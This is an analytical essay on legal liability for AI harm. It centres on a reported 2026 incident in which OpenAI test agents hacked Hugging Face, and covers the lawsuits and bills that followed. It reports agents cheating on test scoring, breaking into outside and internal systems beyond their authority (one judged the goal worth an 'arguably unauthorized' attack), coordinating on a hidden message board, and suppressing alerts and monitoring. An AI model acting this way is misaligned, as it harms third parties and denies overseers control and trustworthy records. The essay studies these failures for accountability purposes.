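The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents had built a message board, although another team had seen signs of one in May. They repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

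OpenAI also chose the conditions of the test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and ran them without the filters that block dangerous activity in its public products. OpenAI did not name the people who made these decisions in either that statement or the August one.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to test models that would not refuse to hack. It uses the results to decide what safeguards a product needs, and testing a model that refuses shows how often it refuses, not how well it can hack. But this did not justify running the tests without the automated monitors OpenAI already had, which read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring would not have made the agents any worse at hacking. OpenAI says the monitors it was using by August would have alerted its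 security staff more than a day before the break-in. However, the company had studied the incident by then, so the monitors available in early July might not have caught it.

The test encouraged agents to keep going. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found them. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores.

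METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, analysed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR also thought the agents' main aim was to work out how the test was scored. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

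Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct what followed. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that OpenAI was responsible for the attack. California's attorney general says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. By any of these accounts, OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in about a week after the break-in began.

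### What Hugging Face lost and what OpenAI changed

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and advised users to change their access tokens. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

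Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. It had to use an open model on its own machines instead. Victims of older attacks did not face this difficulty. OpenAI had removed the safety filters from the agents that carried out the attack.

Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the cost of the clean-up. OpenAI's statements mention help with the investigation and with improving Hugging Face's defences, but no payment.

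The attack also disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company locked away the research model that led the attack, paused some training of models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the activity. These changes are sensible, and some are close to what a court might have ordered. But they are voluntary, and OpenAI could reverse them if it began to fall behind a competitor.

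### Blaming a rogue machine

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so it is easiest to blame the agents. OpenAI wrote that they took "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is true but incomplete.

People at OpenAI controlled the conditions that made the attack possible. They decided to weaken the safeguards, leave the monitors off and resume testing after the outage. They gave the agents tasks that might have no solution, without a good way to stop. OpenAI also found that agents had cheated increasingly during an earlier training run, and that the training had rewarded them for it. The scapegoat test compares blame with control, and a story that blames rogue AI leaves out nearly everyone who could have decided differently.

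The comparison is less simple than it was with Horizon, because agents in the same situation did not all attack. One agent described the hacking as "clearly unethical" and took no part. Another noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but thought the goal might justify it. The outcome therefore depended partly on the agents themselves. Still, an agent has no money to compensate anyone, and nobody knows how to make one answer for its actions in the way a person can. Locking away the model can stop it from doing more harm, but the people who trained and tested it can build another.

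OpenAI soon moved away from the rogue-machine story. Its July statement emphasized how capable the models had become and did not mention the warnings in May. In August, the company described the missed warnings and the lack of monitors, and said that the incident "should never have occurred". By then it had accepted much of the blame, but it still had not said who had made the decisions.

### A predictable result of company culture

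Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames the attack on an internal culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and he rejects the story of a rogue machine. In the lawsuit he filed on 16 November, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

The warnings in May support him, as does the quick resumption of tests in July, only days after agents had brought down an internal service. But those facts also fit a version of the problem of many hands, which does not depend on greed or haste. One team at OpenAI had seen the agents communicating, another had to decide how to respond to the outage, and the information did not reach the people with the authority to act on it. OpenAI seems to accept this explanation, since it says it is writing clearer rules about who must respond to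 a warning and who can stop a test.

To prove a bad culture, the state would need internal evidence, for example that a manager refused to delay a test because of a deadline. Blaming "culture" also leaves unclear who should have acted, as did the "failure of imagination" that the September 11 commission described. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and leaves room to add 100 others, but it does not name an executive.

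CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta's statement that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They may range from incidents that harmed nobody to ones as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

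Without dates, the total is also weak evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen. If OpenAI knew of 30 such cases by the end of June, it could hardly claim surprise in July. If it found nearly all of them afterwards, by searching old records with better monitors, they show how poor its earlier monitoring was but not what its managers knew at the time.

Some of the other incidents were serious. The complaint describes attacks on repositories of widely used code and on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. It also says that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the software distribution service RubyGems in May and that the public learned of this only after July.

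### A problem that every laboratory has

OpenAI has replied that California is singling it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit concerned "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Other AI companies have reported similar break-ins. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models had planted malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Celebitchy's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risk from automated agents* quotes an NPR report that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they should not have. The testing methods are widespread too. Johnson (2026), in *California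 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

These disclosures show that OpenAI is not alone, but not whether it is typical. Nobody has published comparable figures for how many tests each company ran, how often its agents escaped and how much harm they did. Suppose one company ran 10 million tests and reported 80 escapes, while another ran 1 million and reported four. The first company's reported rate would be twice the second's, but it might only have looked harder for escapes.

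Even if OpenAI's testing is typical of the industry, that would not necessarily excuse the company. In 1928 two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried reliable radios then, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could similarly find that all the leading AI laboratories test their agents carelessly.

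A stronger version of OpenAI's complaint is that much of the state's case comes from the company's own reports, so a laboratory that finds or reports fewer incidents might avoid a lawsuit. Accident investigators promise not to assign blame so that people aren't discouraged from finding and reporting problems. In July, though, staying silent might not have protected OpenAI for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

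### What a claimant would have to prove

If Hugging Face sued, it would have several advantages. OpenAI has identified itself, has admitted weakening its safeguards and can afford to pay. Hugging Face would still need a legal rule that covers what happened.

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused Hugging Face's losses. Weil, who wrote within days of OpenAI's first statement, thought this could be difficult. He argued that reducing the safeguards was not clearly unreasonable, given the value of testing a less restricted model and what OpenAI knew at the time.

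The case looks stronger since the August report, because Hugging Face could now attack the lack of monitoring and leave the reduced safeguards alone. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose monitoring these tests would have cost $100,000, the chance of a break-in without it was 2%, and a break-in would do $20 million of damage to outsiders. If monitoring would stop three-quarters of break-ins, it prevents an expected loss of

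0.02 × 0.75 × $20 million = $300,000

so leaving it out was careless. Cancelling the test would have prevented the whole expected loss of $400,000, but if the results were worth $5 million, a careful company would still have run it. A court could therefore find the reduced safeguards reasonable and the lack of monitoring unreasonable.

OpenAI would probably argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular flaws its agents found. It could also ask a jury to assign part of the fault to Hugging Face, whose systems had security flaws of their own, as the Florida jury divided the fault between Tesla and the driver.

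If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an exercise, vicarious liability would have required OpenAI to pay, even if it had hired and supervised that employee carefully. The rule does not apply to an AI agent, at least for now, because the agent is not an employee and the law does not treat it as a person who can commit a wrong.

Weil considers what would happen if it did. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil compares OpenAI's agents to the first bouncer, because they used unlawful means to pursue the high score that OpenAI had asked for. But the August report describes some agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. A court might say that those agents had left their post. The rule would then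 protect developers most when their agents strayed furthest from their instructions, which is when the agents may be most dangerous.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission, and Weil thinks that wording excludes this case because no human intended the break-in. California's law covers anyone who knowingly gains or causes such access. A claimant might use the agents' written reasoning as proof of knowledge, since one agent wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised. But a court would have to accept that an agent can know something in the legal sense, and that its knowledge counts as OpenAI's.

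The claimant could instead try to prove that employees were wilfully blind, which roughly means that they suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. OpenAI's account of the May warnings describes poor communication, which is not enough to prove wilful blindness. An email in which a manager told staff not to look into the messages would be much stronger evidence.

Weil prefers strict liability, which doesn't require a claimant to prove fault. He argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same legal category as blasting and keeping wild animals. OpenAI had rules forbidding this kind of conduct, training meant to make its models follow them, and an isolated environment with very limited network access. Weil says that none of these was obviously careless, yet together they still failed. A claimant would have to persuade a judge that the activity is uncommon and seriously dangerous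 even with reasonable care, and then show that this danger caused the harm.

The later evidence weakens Weil's example. If OpenAI could have prevented the attack with monitors it already owned, the case shows the danger of careless testing and is weaker evidence about careful testing. The state's argument conflicts with Weil's on this point, because the more predictable and preventable the attack was, the less it supports his claim that care is not enough.

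OpenAI's public defence, however, helps him. If every major laboratory has lost control of its agents, including those that took reasonable precautions, then the danger probably does not come from one company's carelessness. OpenAI's defence against a charge of negligence is close to the argument for holding the whole industry strictly liable.

A reasonable objection is that strict liability would punish companies for testing. OpenAI ran the test to learn how dangerous its models were, and society wants developers to learn that before release. But the company would owe money only if the test harmed somebody, so it could reduce what it might owe by testing in a better-sealed environment. It would also gain little from skipping the test if it were strictly liable for harm done by its released models. It is harder to decide whom the rule should cover. A university that trains a small model to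 sort photographs doesn't create the kind of danger that justifies strict liability, and a judge would need some way to distinguish it from OpenAI.

A **public nuisance** claim is usually brought by a government, which must show that the defendant substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public, such as the use of a river or a road, and affected a considerable number of people. The state does not have to have been harmed itself. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value.

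The difficulty is that the known break-ins harmed particular organisations, while the harm to the public is mostly still to come. German judges dismissed Lliuya's claim because the flood he feared was too unlikely. A Californian judge may likewise have to decide how likely a more harmful escape is, and the records of the 80 incidents would be the best evidence.

### An advocacy group sues

Hugging Face did not appear inclined to sue, so Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's computers, and that OpenAI employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

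LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private groups challenge unlawful or unfair business practices if they have lost money or property as a result. LASST says it lost staff time and money responding to the hack. In 2023 California's supreme court ruled that such losses can qualify, as long as the organisation did not incur them merely to prepare its case.

The suit also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed in 2025. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore would not be able to defend itself by arguing that its agents had acted on their own.

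The rule stops a defendant from using "the AI did it" as a defence, but it does not create a new duty to pay, so a claimant must still prove negligence or some other legal wrong. The defendant can also still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, which may be a defence if no careful company could have predicted what the AI would do. In a case like this, that argument could rest on much the same evidence as the one the rule excludes.

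LASST is asking for a court order rather than damages. The order would stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission, or causing others to do so, and from using unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The ban on knowing access might achieve little. If no human at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing in July, it would not have covered the attack unless the agents' knowledge counted. The ban on unfair practices is broader and would let a judge examine how OpenAI runs its tests. Constantin reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

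### California's suit

The state sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. In the second claim, it accuses OpenAI of letting its agents enter other people's systems and of misleading the public about the safety of its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it removed safeguards and overlooked signs that agents had escaped.

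The accusation of deception may be the easiest to prove. The state would mainly have to compare OpenAI's public statements with its records, and would not have to show that a false promise caused the break-in. As in Boulder's suit against the oil companies, this makes fault easier to establish but shifts attention from the dangerous conduct to what the company said about it.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, pay civil penalties and give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. NPR reported that the state asked for "monetary damages", but the complaint's title lists only penalties, an injunction and similar remedies.

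| What a court might order | Who would receive the money |
|---|---|
| Civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant | Public funds |
| Restitution | People whose money or property OpenAI obtained unfairly, such as misled customers |
| Surrender of profits | Not Hugging Face, unless a court directed otherwise |
| Changes to testing (both suits) | Nobody |

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

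80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted every customer who saw a misleading promise, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. The number of incidents may therefore matter less to the bill than the number of people who read OpenAI's safety claims.

Hugging Face would probably receive nothing from either suit. Restitution would return money or property that OpenAI had taken, but Hugging Face's main loss was the cost of cleaning up, which OpenAI never received. To get compensation, Hugging Face would have to bring its own suit or negotiate.

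Pusateri replied that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct the behaviour of its models. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. By mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The state also had a financial reason not to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta may still have political reasons to sue a famous company.

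### Other governments

Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a different danger. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public, including children. Florida's complaint, unlike California's, names an executive. On 28 September Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

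Fifteen states have jointly demanded an explanation of the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI says the model was only for internal research. The mistake matters because rules that apply only once a company releases a product would not have covered this test.

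Several large AI companies signed an agreement with the White House in September to develop the technology responsibly, but it isn't legally binding. California says in its complaint that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The state can use that as evidence of a wider danger, but its suit would not compensate Australia.

### Who holds the evidence

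Nearly every route to liability depends on records that OpenAI controls. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and still could not tell whose model had attacked it. The log could not have shown what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May, why they left the monitors off or who let the tests resume.

The independent investigation only partly fills that gap. METR and Redwood wrote 91 pages, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Those dates cover the attack but leave out the warnings in May and June, which matter most to a negligence claim, and most of the week in which agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has described both periods itself, but outsiders have not checked its account in the same detail. Unlike METR and Redwood, the NTSB could decide for itself to look at Uber's hiring, software and safety policies over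 several years.

OpenAI's description of the incident has also changed. A week after its first statement, it disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on outside services, and the May warnings became public in August. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections do not show bad faith, because dated updates let readers see what a company knew and when. That is fair, and a company that waited until it was certain would have told Hugging Face's users much less in July. But outsiders can't tell from the updates alone what OpenAI has still not disclosed.

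The attorney general says his subpoenas produced very little. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that he demanded information as part of a wider investigation of the company's models. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. A judge can now order it to hand over internal documents, which may settle the dispute.

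The evidence is better than in most accidents in one respect, because the agents wrote down their reasoning as they worked. Investigators can read what the agents were trying to do at particular moments. In Vasquez's case, investigators had to infer where her attention was from a video and her phone records. But the agents' records are useful only if they are complete. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If an agent can do that, the company's records may leave out the incidents that matter most.

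Courts could borrow the disclosure rule that lawyers proposed after the Horizon scandal. An AI developer would have to reveal its known incidents and any gaps in its monitoring, and then prove that these had not contributed to the harm. That would give developers a reason to keep their monitors running, since they would otherwise have no records to defend themselves with.

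## Laws and contracts that decide who pays for AI harm

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, but criminals also send AI agents to break into companies on purpose. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the cybersecurity company NorForge, described how one Chinese-speaking hacker got into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* reports that the hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and left the rest to the agents. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the hacker spent roughly $5,000 on AI models, or $50 for each company breached. He thought the agents used a mixture of China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, though TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100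 company websites using AI agents* says this is very difficult to determine.

Executives at Reuters NEXT, a conference in New York that December, disagreed about who should pay for such attacks. According to bdnews24 (2026), Steve Cahillane of Kraft Heinz wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" for the companies that create the models, but he wasn't sure who should pay. Carol Tomé of UPS said she would feel very responsible if something happened to her company's data. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's infrastructure, compared the question to whether computer manufacturers should be liable when people use their machines to do harm.

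Vahdat's comparison fits a model that people download and run on their own computers. It is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because a laptop maker never learns what its customers do, while the developer handles every request and can close an account.

Suppose a criminal pays for a commercial AI model of this second type and uses it to break into 100 small firms. Each firm loses $50,000 in stolen payments, lost sales and repairs, so together they lose $5 million. The criminal owes all of it, but nobody can find him, or he has already spent the money. Unless the law makes somebody else pay, the firms bear the loss themselves.

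### What the firms could claim under existing American law

The firms could sue the developer for negligence, but American courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for a crime someone else chose to commit. The firms would have to show that the developer could foresee the crime and had a duty to guard against it. Foreseeability has been easier to prove since October 2026, because a developer can no longer claim that such attacks are unheard of. But courts generally don't award negligence damages for financial losses, such as stolen money or lost sales, unless the claimant also suffered injury or property damage, so a firm whose server the agents wrecked would have a better case than one that only lost money.

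Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 bring a civil claim. Every firm in the example meets that test. But the Act mainly covers people who break in intentionally, and it expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. The firms therefore have a good claim under the Act against the criminal but hardly any claim against the developer. California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously would not help them either, because the developer would blame the criminal, not the AI.

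### What the chatbot-death suits have settled

Product liability might offer another route, since a claimant can base a case on a defect in the product without proving that anyone was careless. But for decades courts were unsure whether software counted as a product. Families whose children died after long conversations with chatbots have pushed courts to decide that question.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed her product liability claim to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction may be hard to maintain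 in later cases, because a chatbot's words largely result from its design.

The ruling only allowed the case to continue. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Other courts can follow the judge's reasoning but do not have to. That reasoning would also do little to help the 100 firms, because American product liability law, like negligence law, usually does not cover purely financial losses.

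### The EU makes software a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which the Florida judge did only provisionally. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A maker can also be liable for a defect its own updates introduced, or for failing to supply a security update it controlled.

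An outsider could find it nearly impossible to prove a defect inside an AI system, so the directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

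The other rule helps claimants who have the evidence but can't make full use of it. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or link, and the company can try to disprove it. British subpostmasters faced the opposite rule. Courts presumed that Horizon worked, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence that it did not.

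In most cases a maker can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence. An AI developer could often make that argument, because researchers can't yet predict everything a model will do. But the defence depends only on whether the defect was discoverable, so a developer whose own tests had shown signs of the behaviour would struggle to use it.

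None of this would compensate the 100 firms, because only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. A baker who trades under her own name and keeps family photographs on the shop's laptop might claim for the laptop and the photographs, but not for a week of lost sales. If the same criminal had destroyed the computers of 100 households, the developer could have owed compensation for them, provided that the model was defective. The criminal's part in the damage would not reduce what the developer owed.

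### Why the European Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, could have helped the firms. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to bring claims based on fault under national law. Companies could have used it to claim for any kind of loss that national law recognised. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, once a claimant had proved that a company was at fault, the court would have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did.

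In the example, firms in France would have benefited more than firms in Germany, because French law compensates purely financial losses much more readily. All of them would still have had to prove that the developer was careless.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no foreseeable agreement on it. Industry groups and several governments thought that the revised Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act already did enough, and the Commission had promised to cut regulation. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that the withdrawal would benefit only big technology companies. The argument that existing EU law did enough was weak for business losses like those in the example, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover them. Claims for such losses now depend on 27 separate national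 laws.

### Strict liability, unless a user meant harm

Two American states have considered making developers strictly liable. Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make developers pay for injuries "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" if their AI did something that would be negligent, wrongful or criminal for a human adult. Because an AI may not intend anything, a court would presume that it had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. New York's bill uses much the same test but protects only people who were not using the system, and it covers only very large models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

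Neither bill would help the 100 firms, because both exclude conduct that the user intended, and the criminal intended the break-ins. The exclusion is reasonable when the user can pay, because a person who decides to commit a crime deserves to bear its cost more than the maker of his tools does. But it works badly when the user has disappeared, as criminals who attack 100 firms usually try to do.

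A small change to the example reverses the result in Rhode Island. Suppose an honest wholesaler takes reasonable care when asking an agent to collect unpaid invoices, but the agent decides to break into the 100 firms' bank accounts, which nobody intended. A human debt collector who did the same would be a criminal, so the developer would owe the $5 million even if its safety testing had been excellent. The bill is meant for AI that goes wrong on its own, as OpenAI's agents did. But it may not cover even that case, because it also excludes conduct that results from the user's negligence. A developer that carelessly tests its own model is also the user, so victims might again have to prove negligence.

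The Rhode Island bill is meant to widen liability, but it could narrow it. Developers would have an "absolute defense" if the AI met the standard of care that applies to humans doing the same job. Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), the previous year's version, applied this defence only to the new strict liability, but the 2026 version extends it to claims under existing law. Suppose a medical chatbot makes an error that a competent doctor might also have made, but that the developer would have caught with a cheap test it skipped. Today the patient could sue over the skipped test. On the wording of the 2026 bill, that claim would fail.

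### Federal bills that would let victims sue

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, shortly after parents of teenagers who had died testified before a Senate committee. The bill would class AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. It covers harm to businesses as well as consumers (Faegre Drinker, 2025), and the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a claimant as "any person". The 100 firms would therefore have a better chance under the bill than under the European directive.

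The firms would still have to prove a defect. For a design defect, they would need to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. The obvious alternative is a filter that refuses to help with hacking, but a developer could answer that a stricter filter would harm defenders. Filters of this kind stopped Hugging Face from using commercial models to analyse the attack on its own servers. The firms might do better to propose that developers check the identity of customers who want help with hacking, which would keep the tools available to security staff and make them harder for an anonymous criminal to get.

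Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, would allow claims for negligence and strict liability that expressly cover financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", claimants would not have to prove that a better one existed. A developer and a deployer that both contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from either.

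That rule could matter more to the firms than anything else in the draft. Suppose a jury assigns 80% of the fault to the criminal and 20% to the developer. If each pays only its own share, the developer owes

20% × $5 million = $1 million

and the firms never see the other $4 million. If a court treated the criminal as a deployer and applied joint and several liability, the firms could collect all $5 million from the developer, which could then try to recover $4 million from the criminal. It seems unfair for a company with a fifth of the fault to pay everything. But somebody has to carry the missing $4 million, and the firms have none of the fault.

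After the Hugging Face attack, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill aimed at hacking, on 1 October 2026. The bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage would also be liable. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

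This answers the example most directly, because the developer would have to pay if its safeguards were poor. If its safeguards were reasonable, it would owe nothing and the firms would bear the $5 million. Hawley had earlier described a narrower rule, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, under which companies would be liable for designing agents "in a reckless fashion". A developer that never thought about criminals using its model would probably fail a reasonable-safeguards standard, but it might not be reckless, because recklessness usually means knowing about a danger and ignoring it.

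A few days later, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, published another draft, the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The 100 firms are third parties because they had no agreement with the developer.

### Federal drafts that deal with catastrophes

Other federal drafts aim to prevent disasters rather than compensate victims. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to publish and follow plans for avoiding catastrophic risks. Developers would also have to submit to outside audits and report incidents, and could face civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year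 preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million a day and the definition of a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of property damage.

The $5 million in the example is far below the $1 billion threshold. Even if the developer had broken the safety rules for 30 days and paid a $30 million penalty, the money would have gone to the government and the 100 firms would have received nothing.

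Anthropic's own draft bill, AEGIS, uses similar limits. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and that no other agency could halt it. Independent evaluators would assess developers, who could pay them directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes the draft as a set of rules on testing, reporting and suspension, which might prevent harm but wouldn't compensate anybody.

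Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also let the government block unsafe models, with an appeal to the federal courts. The duty of care would help victims only if the final text let them sue developers for breaching it.

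All three drafts would override some state laws. The House version would override only laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, not laws on their use, and only for three years. Ordinary negligence law is not specific to AI and would probably survive. A strict-liability law like Rhode Island's is less certain to survive, because a developer could argue that making it pay for every injury regulates how it builds models, much as federal judges decided that New York's charge on oil companies regulated emissions.

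Supporters of a federal override say that conflicting state rules are expensive to follow. This complaint is fair for disclosure forms and audits, because a company may have to do the same work several times. It is less convincing for compensation, because carmakers and drug manufacturers already face different liability laws in each state. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI regulation, calls the override a "generational mistake". In June, Anthropic itself wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. It is debatable whether AEGIS would be strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

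| Proposal | New claim for the 100 firms against the developer? | Effect on state law | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 8052 | No, because the criminal intended the harm | Adds to it, but gives developers a new defence | No recorded progress by June 2026 |
| New York A8833 | No, for the same reason | Adds to it | Sent to committee, January 2026 |
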